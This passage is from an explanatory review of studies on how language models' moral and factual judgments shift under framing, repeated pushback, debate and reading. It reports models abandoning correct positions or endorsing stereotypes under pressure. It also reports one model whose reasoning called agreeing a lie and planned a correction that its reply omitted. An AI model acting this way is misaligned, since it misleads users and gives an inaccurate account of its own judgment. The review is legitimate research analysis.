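A question can also keep the story unchanged but ask about the opposite action. Someone who would leave a meeting to help a roommate should answer yes to "Do you leave?" and no to "Do you stay?" *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models too often answered no to both.

The researchers tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Their first experiment gave the models and 285 people the same 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Later experiments used reworded dilemmas, with 474 new participants, and everyday situations adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say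 No*, people's answers in the Reddit situations differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Neither defence of framing helps much here. If leaving and staying are the only options, no hidden information could justify rejecting both. Some of the Reddit questions had one version about whether a person would be in the wrong for doing something and another about whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. Answering "no" to both is consistent if either choice is acceptable. But human participants answered the same questions with a much smaller gap between the two versions, so this probably explains only part of the models' bias.

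Cheung and colleagues also reported an omission bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. When altruism conflicted with self-interest, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

Whether someone acts or stands by is a fact about the case, so this is not strictly a framing effect. Philosophers disagree about how much that fact matters, and a model could defensibly hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But that view would not explain why, as Dolan reports, the models preferred inaction in the moral dilemmas even when acting broke no moral rule.

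Chatbot training may have caused both biases. In the last experiment, the version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot showed both, while the version that had only learned to predict text and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither. This comparison covers only one family of models, so other developers' training could have different effects.

Newer models are still biased on yes-or-no questions, but the direction has changed in some of them. Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations, and the form of the question measurably biased every configuration in at least one way. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no", as the models in the earlier study did, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna leaned toward "yes". Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with only small biases at maximum reasoning.

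#### Questions that name an answer

The form of a question also affects factual answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduced FramingQA, a benchmark built from 756 legal, financial, medical and robotics cases. The study tested nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on the three text-based types of case. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must recognize that the main legal issue is court procedure rather than consumer law. The questions included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" Some also mentioned facts that supported one of the answers.

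On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 52.4% to 61.0% accuracy, but no model got every question right for any case. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 48.0% to 60.3%, and the models got every question right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

The zero is less striking than it sounds. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no questions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time would get all of them right in only about 4% of cases if its errors were independent. The models here did barely better than chance. Some of the negative questions are also ambiguous, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean that it is a courts question or that it isn't.

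The direction of the errors is better evidence that framing affects the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55% to 62% when the wording was neutral, 70% to 90% when it favoured the right answer and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Most of this effect is a fault, because the text contained what the models needed to answer. A user's guess could be useful evidence if the case were unclear. The questions were about facts, so the results can't show how the same models would judge what is fair or better.

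#### Better and worse

A comparison can also be reworded from "A is better than B" to "B is worse than A". In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) studied how this affects stereotyping in eight open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. One of their tests described two people from different social groups and asked which one had a particular good or bad quality. The description never gave enough information to tell, so the right answer was always "unknown". The models' average bias toward the stereotype was about twice as large for questions about bad qualities as for questions about good ones.

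The study's opening example treats "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as the same stereotype, but they are not equivalent, because a person can be both rational and emotional. The result is still evidence of a fault, because neither wording supplied the missing information, so "unknown" was the correct answer both times.

### FRAGILE and emphasis framing

The largest of these studies is mostly about emphasis. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-way choices drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Other language models rewrote the cases in three ways:

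- *Value-tinted narration* retold the situation so that a particular value, such as security or personal freedom, stood out.
- *Time slice* stressed the immediate effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- *Vividness* described one option as a concrete scene.

The researchers noted which option the model chose at first, then designed each frame to favour the other one, so the frames were not a random sample of possible wordings. They took the majority of ten answers for each version, and also measured how often the verdict changed under an ordinary paraphrase. The table shows the flip rate for each kind of framing, with the paraphrase rate in brackets.

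| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The average flip rate in the paper's abstract is 28.6%, which matches the average for Llama 3.1 8B. The average was 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen. Paraphrases also flipped many verdicts, so much of the flipping is not specific to framing. Beyond the effect of paraphrasing, value-tinted narration had a clear effect, time slice had a smaller one, and vividness had none.

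Hwang and colleagues found the same ranking in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where value-tinted narration flipped 30.5% and 40.6% of verdicts. In their test of Llama 3.1 70B, verdicts flipped 86.1% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same for all three framings. This seems more likely to reflect a problem with that test than extreme sensitivity to wording, because even random answers would differ only half the time and vividness had almost no effect on the smaller models.

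#### Did the facts stay the same?

A language model scored how well each rewrite preserved the facts, and the averages ranged from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5. Three researchers rated a sample and gave similarly high scores. But some of the published examples contain important changes, even though all of them received full marks.

In one example, the narrator could prevent a disaster by sacrificing a child. In the original, the sacrifice would certainly work. In the version that stresses security, it is the *only* way to prevent the disaster, which is a new fact and a strong reason to go ahead. In another example, an option to fund a community's immediate needs became an option to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different policy.

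The time-slice results for medical triage have a similar problem. The framing flipped 78.8% of Llama's verdicts, 56.0% of Mistral's and 55.2% of Qwen's, each far more than a paraphrase did. But triage is supposed to put the most urgent patients first, so moving a patient up the list may be the right response to a rewrite in which that patient's treatment matters "right now".

The largest effects in FRAGILE are also the easiest to defend, because a value-tinted story can bring out a reason that the model had neglected, as Bermúdez describes, and some of the stories supply new reasons. The paraphrase baseline is stronger evidence of a fault. Its rewordings were not meant to favour either option, but they changed 11% to 23% of verdicts on average. Some of these changes probably come from near-ties or imperfect paraphrases. All three models are also small and were released in 2024 or earlier.

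### Attempts to reduce framing effects

Hwang and colleagues tried several simple remedies on the same three models. They told the models to be objective, asked them to reason before answering, and adjusted their internal activity with an existing steering method. The overall flip rate rose in every case. With the instruction to be objective, it rose to between 50.7% and 53.1%.

The remedies may not have made the models more sensitive to framing. Unrelated answers to a two-way choice would also produce flip rates near 50%, and according to the paper, the prompts often shifted the models' answers to the original questions too. The reasoning condition also allowed only 150 tokens, so some of the reasoning may have been cut short.

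Their own method, VALIGN, intervenes in both the prompt and the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads. It has three parts:

1. An instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of the text and rely on its core values.
2. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions, record a direction in the hidden state from that question, and push the model in that direction when it makes a choice.
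3. They find the four directions in which the hidden state moves most when the time frame or vividness changes, and remove the hidden state's component along each one.

In symbols, the last two parts replace the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αw − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

where w is the direction for the model's values, α sets the strength of the push, and v₁ to v₄ are the directions to remove. After the removal, the new hidden state has no component along any of the four.

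VALIGN lowered the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. In the paper's appendix, a few sentences of general instruction about values in the system prompt cut the rate to 20.8% for Llama and 22.0% for Qwen. The Qwen rate is almost as low as with VALIGN, which is at odds with the paper's conclusion that prompts alone fail.

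Zhang and colleagues also had some success with prompts. Telling models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced changes between gain and loss wordings from 34.2% to 22.8%. Rewriting each question to state both probabilities cut the figure to 6.7%, but it also made the two versions identical, so only random variation was left. This is practical for software that can edit a user's question, but it doesn't make the model itself less sensitive to wording.

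Lim and colleagues had the model consider the opposite wording, write itself guidelines on fairness and then revise its answer. On their test with missing information, the gap between wordings fell by an average of 92%. Because "unknown" was always correct on that test, a model could close the gap by giving that answer more often. Doing so would not help a city choose between a bus line and a library.

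Lowering the flip rate can also make answers less accurate. Hwang and colleagues checked the models' answers under VALIGN against an answer key for the questions about conflicting social roles. Qwen's accuracy rose under all three framings, by up to 16.5 percentage points. Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points, and Mistral's fell by 18.8 points under value-tinted narration. The researchers suggest that the method pushed some models toward their own stated values when the task required them to weigh people's obligations.

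## Social pressure and argument in conversation

A framing experiment changes the text before a model answers. In a persuasion experiment, the model answers first and someone then tries to change the answer. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher asks the model a question, such as whether a city should fund a bus line or a library, and records the answer.
2. A persuader, usually a second language model, argues against that answer for one or more turns.
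3. The researcher asks the original question again while the conversation is still in the model's context.
4. The researcher compares the two answers and calculates a flip rate over many questions.

The flip rate depends on the persuader as well as the model, so a low rate may only mean that the persuader was weak. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press 100 false factual claims on DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the user followed a fixed script, the model failed to hold the correct position for five turns in 20% of cases. When a language model wrote each objection in response to the previous reply, the failure rate was 50%, or 33% if the persuading model could use only four tactics instead of 24. A less capable model in the user's role was almost as persuasive over five turns (46%) but clearly less so over 25 (75%, compared with 92%).

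The answer format matters too, because a rating can record a large shift that leaves a two-way verdict unchanged.

A control conversation shows how often a model changes its answer without any persuasion tactic. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-nano for its position on controversial topics, such as whether to limit the risks that the first Mars colonists may take. The model changed its position 90% of the time when the persuader cited authorities, compared with 80% in a baseline that used no persuasion tactic. Llama 3.1 8B changed its position more often in the baseline (87%) than under any of the five tactics (66% to 81%).

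Testing a model with pressure in only one direction can also mislead. *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* found that a model's initial preference poorly predicted how a cue would affect its choices, and that some choices shifted away from the option the cue favoured.

### What ten rounds of debate changed

Jiayi Geng and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which models from different developers had taken opposite positions, and ran each one three times. In one dilemma, street artists want to stage a loud performance criticizing surveillance, but the city can't review their sound and projection permits for two weeks. The model had to decide whether the performance should go ahead.

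In the debate condition, two models defended opposite answers and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds using an assigned technique, such as presenting facts and research. The table shows how often a model's answers and actions changed.

| Model | Debate: stated answer | Debate: action | Facts and research: stated answer | Facts and research: action |
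|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Geng and colleagues also asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and measured movement toward the opposite side as

d = s × (rating after − rating before)

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. GPT-5 moved by an average of 29.2 points in debate and 29.4 under facts and research. Its flip rate was 18 percentage points higher in the second condition even though its ratings moved by almost the same amount, so the extra flips probably involved answers that were already near the middle.

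In conversations with two to ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in stated answers appeared early, while the change in actions kept growing as the conversations got longer.

In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often shift more. GPT-5's results fit that claim, but Claude Sonnet 4's stated answers shifted about as little as GPT-OSS-120B's. The comparison is also imprecise, because the researchers tested the two closed models on different dilemmas from the two open ones.

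#### How much of this was persuasion?

The researchers' choice of questions could have produced flips on its own. Suppose two models each choose the bus line with probability 0.9, and a researcher keeps only the cases in which their first answers differ. In each case, one model has given its usual answer and would change it 10% of the time if asked again, while the other has given its unusual answer and would change it 90% of the time. On average, the models would change their answers 50% of the time without any persuasion, compared with a noise floor of 18% without this selection.

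This extreme case assumes that the models have identical preferences. Claude's flip rate of about 25% suggests that many of its disagreements with the other model were more stable than this case implies. But Geng and colleagues did not run a control conversation without persuasion, so their results don't show how much of GPT-5's 54.7% came from chance.

The totals also combine the dilemmas with the safety queries, and the paper gives no separate figures. In the safety queries, one model had agreed to a request and the other had refused it. One request was for a guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law that allows such gifts. The researchers report that Claude often refused such requests, which made it more likely to convince the other model that they were harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have been decisions to refuse. Those decisions could have been sensible,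 and they are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would compare two public projects.

The figures for actions also need careful interpretation. In the street performance case, the researchers asked the model what it would do as a city official and gave it three options, one of them a compromise. GPT-5-mini then assigned the reply to one of two sides. A model that recommended a compromise both times could therefore be counted as switching sides if the details changed slightly.

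Other tests gave the model software tools. In one, it had to approve or deny a traveller's entry at a border checkpoint, and the judge treated a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But the traveller had no documents, and someone who wants looser rules might still enforce the existing ones.

### Do models respond to reasons or to cues?

A model that weighs reasons well should usually respond more to an argument than to social pressure. Geng and colleagues tried to persuade models with facts, endorsements by respected people, and appeals to values, social norms and empathy. Depending on the technique, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 60.8% to 72.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 37.8% to 42.2%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 22.8% to 24.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly discounted endorsements, which changed 15.1% of its answers, compared with 27.2% for facts.

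These results suggest that the other three models hardly distinguished reasons from cues, but the techniques probably overlapped. The researchers told each persuader to centre its case on one technique, and over ten rounds an appeal to respected supporters could easily include the supporters' reasons.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two more cleanly. They had three copies of the same small model discuss 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgment. They repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They then edited what one copy read, so that it saw another copy's answer without the reasoning or the reasoning without the final answer line. The measure was

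m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where X is the copy's previous answer and Y is the answer the other copy supported. For Qwen, the bare answer raised m by 0.59 and the reasoning raised it by 1.31. If a model were evenly split between two options, those shifts would raise the probability of Y to 64% and 79%. On the questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two effects combined, depending on the model.

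So these models responded to more than the fact that another copy disagreed. This doesn't show that they could tell good reasoning from bad, since a long passage that repeatedly supports one answer might also sway them.

Batra and colleagues also described the other copy to the reader as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor track record on similar questions. Changing the track record moved m by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model, while changing the professor or public status moved it by 0.01 to 0.79. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a copy with no description. This ordering is sensible for factual questions, but it is less clear what a good track record on moral questions would be.

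#### Explanations that come after the change

A model's explanation of why it changed its answer is not reliable evidence of what caused the change. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to switch answers, after the models had read the other copies' messages but before they had written any reasoning. When made to answer immediately, the models gave the new answer in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases.

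In a control condition, each copy reconsidered the question the same number of times without seeing the others' messages. In this condition, the models gave the new answer immediately in only 12.6% to 35.4% of the cases in which they later switched. Reading another copy's message therefore often determined the model's answer before it wrote its explanation.

### The effect of answering first

Before-and-after experiments make a model answer before anyone challenges it, which can affect how firm the model seems. The clearest evidence is in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025). In this study, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault in the 1,000 Reddit quarrels, out of 3,272, on which commenters disagreed most. The instructions told the models to put reaching the correct verdict first and not to change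 their verdicts just to agree.

In the parallel version, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% of quarrels and Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. Those percentages include the 53.6% of quarrels on which the two models agreed immediately. In the rest, Gemini changed its verdict about 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1% of the time. GPT-4.1 was almost as firm against Claude, changing 3.1% of its verdicts while Claude changed 28.2%.

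The two models agreed on 66.1% of quarrels when they answered in parallel. When they spoke in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed with it only about 40% of the time, less often than when it had not seen GPT-4.1's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts to separate these effects. The table shows how much two influences multiplied the odds that a language model would give a particular verdict.

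| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | Another model has just given this verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Either figure for GPT-4.1 would raise a 50% probability to about 90%. GPT-4.1 was therefore easy to influence before it gave a verdict and hard to move afterward. A test that always collects the model's answer first would measure only its resistance after the verdict. This matters for the city example because a resident may well name their preferred project before asking for the model's opinion.

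Batra and colleagues found a related effect in their small models. When they relabelled a message from another copy of the model as the model's own previous answer, without changing its wording, m moved toward that message by 0.75 to 1.30. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had only about a fortieth of that effect. Part of a model's apparent firmness may therefore come from seeing an answer labelled as its own.

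Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so the verdict on any one quarrel is uncertain, but random variation is unlikely to explain such large differences over 1,000 quarrels. When instructed to give consensus as much weight as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, with the largest increase in GPT-4.1, but they did not end up agreeing more often.

#### Agreement after a debate

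When a debate ended in agreement, the values that the models appealed to in their explanations also overlapped more than before. The models might have accepted each other's reasons, or they might have written explanations to fit verdicts they had already adopted. The interrupted answers in Batra and colleagues' study make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

That study also measured how much independent evidence a group's agreement provides. If ρ is the correlation between three copies' correctness, the group is worth

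n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is three if the copies make unrelated errors and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they had reconsidered separately. The calculation needs an answer key, so it covers only questions that have one. Even so, three copies that recommend the bus line after a long discussion may provide little more evidence than one.

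### Twenty-five turns with a stubborn user

Tang and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 for much longer than most earlier studies did. A language model played a user who never conceded and made a new one-sentence objection each turn. The simulated user could choose from 23 kinds of fallacy or simply disagree, so a tested model that gave in was almost always yielding to pressure rather than to a good argument.

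In 100 conversations, the user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. In another 100, the user asked for advice while assuming a stereotype about a social group was true.

A judge scored each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse, where the model stated the user's claim as a general truth). Each conversation ended at its first collapse. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

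| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The failure figures for false facts include 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model's first reply did not give the correct position. Most of the other failures happened under pressure, and a five-turn test would have missed many of them. On stereotypes, three of the four models collapsed mostly within ten turns, and few of the remaining conversations collapsed later.

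Models resisted pressure to endorse stereotypes better than pressure to accept false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training explicitly penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no equivalent training teaches a model to maintain a fact when a user keeps disputing it. If so, the stereotype results are a poor guide to how well the same models would maintain a choice between a bus line and a library, because developers have no approved answer to train for that choice.

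The lowest rates may also partly reflect judging errors. A conversation counts as a collapse if the judge reports one in any single reply, so the rate can only rise as conversations get longer. If the judge wrongly reported a collapse in 1% of replies, 21% of conversations would seem to collapse over 24 turns (1 − 0.99²⁴), which is about the rate for Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. A 1% error rate could not explain collapse rates above 90%. A person who labelled 100 replies agreed with the judge on 88 of them. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also played the user and was one of the models under test.

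The strict definition of collapse also leaves out some serious failures. In one conversation, the user, a traveller, insisted that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The model did not endorse the claim, but it told the user to treat everyone in the country as a threat. This advice was discriminatory, but the reply scored 1 and so did not count as a collapse.

#### What the models' reasoning contained

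Reasoning text was available for three of the commercial models. When these models collapsed on a stereotype, their reasoning contained the correct position in 65% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 87% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the cases that had reasoning text. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a description of agreeing as a lie and a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction. This suggests that many collapses were sycophancy rather than a change of judgment, though the correct position can appear in the reasoning without determining the answer.

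The score fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 25.6% of appeals to credibility, 21.6% of plain disagreements and 20.0% of faulty logical arguments. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Assigning the tactics at random could show whether emotional appeals caused the difference.

### Reading without a persuader

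A model's answers can also shift after it reads a text, even when nobody is using the text to persuade it. Geng and colleagues had six models answer 51 policy questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words from each of 14 political works. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 12.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. The researchers attribute the small changes in the two open models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, to a limited ability to use long texts, so these models' stability may not reflect firmer views.

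The effect was smaller, from 1.7% to 10.8%, when the models researched the same works online. This may be because they often kept only short excerpts and summaries.

The models' answers generally moved toward the politics of the text they read, and conservative texts had more effect. GPT-5 changed 31.4% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, but only 2.0% after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The initial answers leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

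Some of the changed answers may have been noise. After reading Karl Marx's *Capital*, Grok 4 changed 27.5% of its two-way answers, but its average rating moved by only 0.1 points on the 100-point scale. After Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, it changed 51.0% of its answers and its ratings moved by 54.4 points, so that effect was clearly real.

It is less clear whether Grok 4 was responding to arguments. In a smaller test on ten topics, the researchers hid the sentences in each book most closely related to the policy being asked about. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after reading conservative works, compared with 90% when it read the full text. It may have adopted the book's general outlook or treated the questions as part of an exercise about the book. But the test doesn't rule out a response to argument, because a general case for limited government bears on many policies.

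### Does persuasion affect later work?

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a conversation could affect an agent's work on an unrelated task. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In the main experiments, the agent ran on GPT-4.1-nano. It first had either a neutral exchange or one in which the researchers argued against its position on a controversial topic. It then researched a subject online or wrote a program.

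After the persuasive exchange, the agent spent 56% longer on web research than after the neutral one (96 seconds compared with 61) and visited 16% more websites. But with no earlier exchange, it spent 83 seconds and visited slightly more websites than in either condition. The neutral exchange may therefore have made the agent less thorough, rather than the persuasive one making it more so. In coding, too, the average time with no earlier exchange (21 seconds) was closer to the average after the persuasive exchange (25 seconds) than after the neutral one (51 seconds).

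Agents did more web research after the persuasion attempt than after the neutral exchange, whether or not they had changed their position. Agents that were easier to persuade also did not reliably show larger changes in their work. The experiment is good evidence that an earlier conversation can affect later work, but not that a changed judgment causes the effect.

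## When changing a judgment is the right response

A flip rate counts both capitulations and warranted updates. Whether a change is warranted depends on the support the model had when it changed its answer, not on whether the new answer was right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, note that credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and that an unsupported claim can happen to be true. A model that switches from the bus line to the library because the user has said "library" five times has capitulated, even if the library is the better project.

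### How far a bare opinion should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × P(opinion, if the bus line is better) / P(opinion, if the library is better)

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the bus line is a better project than the library, so the odds are 7 to 3. An adviser then recommends the library without giving a reason. If this adviser picks the better project 60% of the time, the chance of hearing "library" is 40% if the bus line is better and 60% if the library is. The new odds are 7/3 × 0.4/0.6, or 14 to 9, and the probability falls to 61%. The model should be less sure but still answer "bus line". If the adviser were right 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 37%, and the model should switch to "library".

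Hearing the same person repeat an opinion provides almost no new evidence, because someone who prefers the library would probably keep saying so whichever project is better. If the model treated five statements from the adviser who is right 60% of the time as five independent opinions, its confidence in its original judgment would drop from 70% to 24%. Models could be giving in during some long conversations because they double count repeated opinions in this way.

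On evaluative questions, the adviser's reliability is hard to know because nobody can check how often a planner's value judgments have been right. The calculation therefore shows that an opinion given without reasons can deserve some weight, but not how much.

### Movement beyond the rational amount

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for an answer key by comparing a model with itself. They ask it for the probability of a claim X, such as that an action is morally acceptable, and then for the probability of X given some extra evidence E. They also ask how likely E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule turns these answers into the probability that the model should have given:

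P*(X given E) = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

If a model assigns X a probability of 0.5, and assigns E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, then its probability for X should rise to 0.67 after it learns E. A rise to 0.8 would be too large, and a rise to 0.55 too small.

The researchers then add an opinion in favour of X to the prompt, attributed to a named third party in one condition and to the user in another. The difference between the resulting shifts in the model's judgment shows how much extra weight the model gives an opinion because the user holds it. They measure each shift in log odds so that shifts at probabilities near 0 or 1 are comparable with shifts near 0.5.

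One study tested six models on moral judgments, on what different countries consider acceptable behaviour, and on how conversations would end. If a model started at a probability of 50%, the average shift after hearing the user's opinion would move Claude Haiku 4.5 to 54%, GPT-4o-mini to 60% and Llama 3.2 1B to 76%. For GPT-4o-mini, about 81% of the shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's, so most of it was not sycophancy in the strict sense. For Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

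Sycophancy can also make a model's probabilities more accurate by accident. Suppose the model in the example gave 0.55 when it should have given 0.67. If the user says the action is acceptable and the model moves to 0.65, its error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02, though it still underweights the evidence. GPT-4o-mini's average error fell from 0.251 to 0.156 when the researchers added the user's opinion and sampled each answer five times. Removing sycophancy from such a model could make its answers worse unless it also learned to respond more to evidence.

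Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increases error when a model has already updated too far. This is true by arithmetic, because a model that has passed the target and moves further in the same direction must end up further from it. Their target also doesn't account for the opinion itself, so the method counts even a sensible response to a well-informed person as movement away from the target. Coherence is a limited standard too, since a model that starts out nearly certain that cruelty is acceptable could follow Bayes' rule perfectly.

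### Testing resistance and acceptance together

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) introduced DuET-PD in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* to measure how well a model resists bad persuasion and how readily it accepts good correction. It uses multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on safety topics such as misinformation. After the model answers, a persuader argues over three turns for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The table shows the results for three of the nine models, and for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained further.

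| Model | Academic: wrong answers corrected | Academic: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama, trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama, trained to resist and accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

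The Llama trained only to resist would rank as the best model in the table on a test of resistance alone, but it had almost stopped changing its answers on safety questions, whoever tried to persuade it. Training both to resist and to accept persuasion worked much better on those questions, but on academic questions the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers. The model may have learned to recognize the safe option, since its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion also rose from 72% to 89%. That would not help with a choice between a bus line and a library, where neither option is the safe one.

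The persuaders either appealed to evidence or simply repeated their claim about which answer was correct. Appeals to evidence led the two GPT models to correct 7.7 percentage points more of their wrong answers than repetition did, but also to abandon 8.7 points more of their right ones, so evidence made these models easier to persuade but not more selective about when to change an answer. The seven open models changed their answers slightly less often in response to evidence than to repetition.

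Models didn't capitulate every time they abandoned an answer, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the misleading appeals, and a model that can't look anything up has no sure way to recognize an invented statistic. It can be reasonable to give such a statistic some weight, even though the resulting answer is wrong.

### Why sycophancy is hard to remove on its own

Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy is part of a more general tendency to use whatever information is in the prompt. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) factual questions with a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the source of the endorsement. The models followed experts and reference works more often than the user, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Telling the models that the user would never see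 the answer made little difference, which is evidence against the view that the models were mainly seeking the user's approval.

The researchers then added questions that the models had first got wrong, each with an endorsement of the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were helpful. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rate was still only 27% for Opus 5, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it also did not accept many good corrections.

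Confidence could justify some of that resistance. On a two-way question, a model that is 95% sure and is told the opposite by a source with 90% accuracy should still be 68% sure of its original answer. This doesn't fully justify Opus 5's resistance, because it had got half of the questions wrong.

Instructions not to defer to the user reduced the influence of both the user and reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four models.

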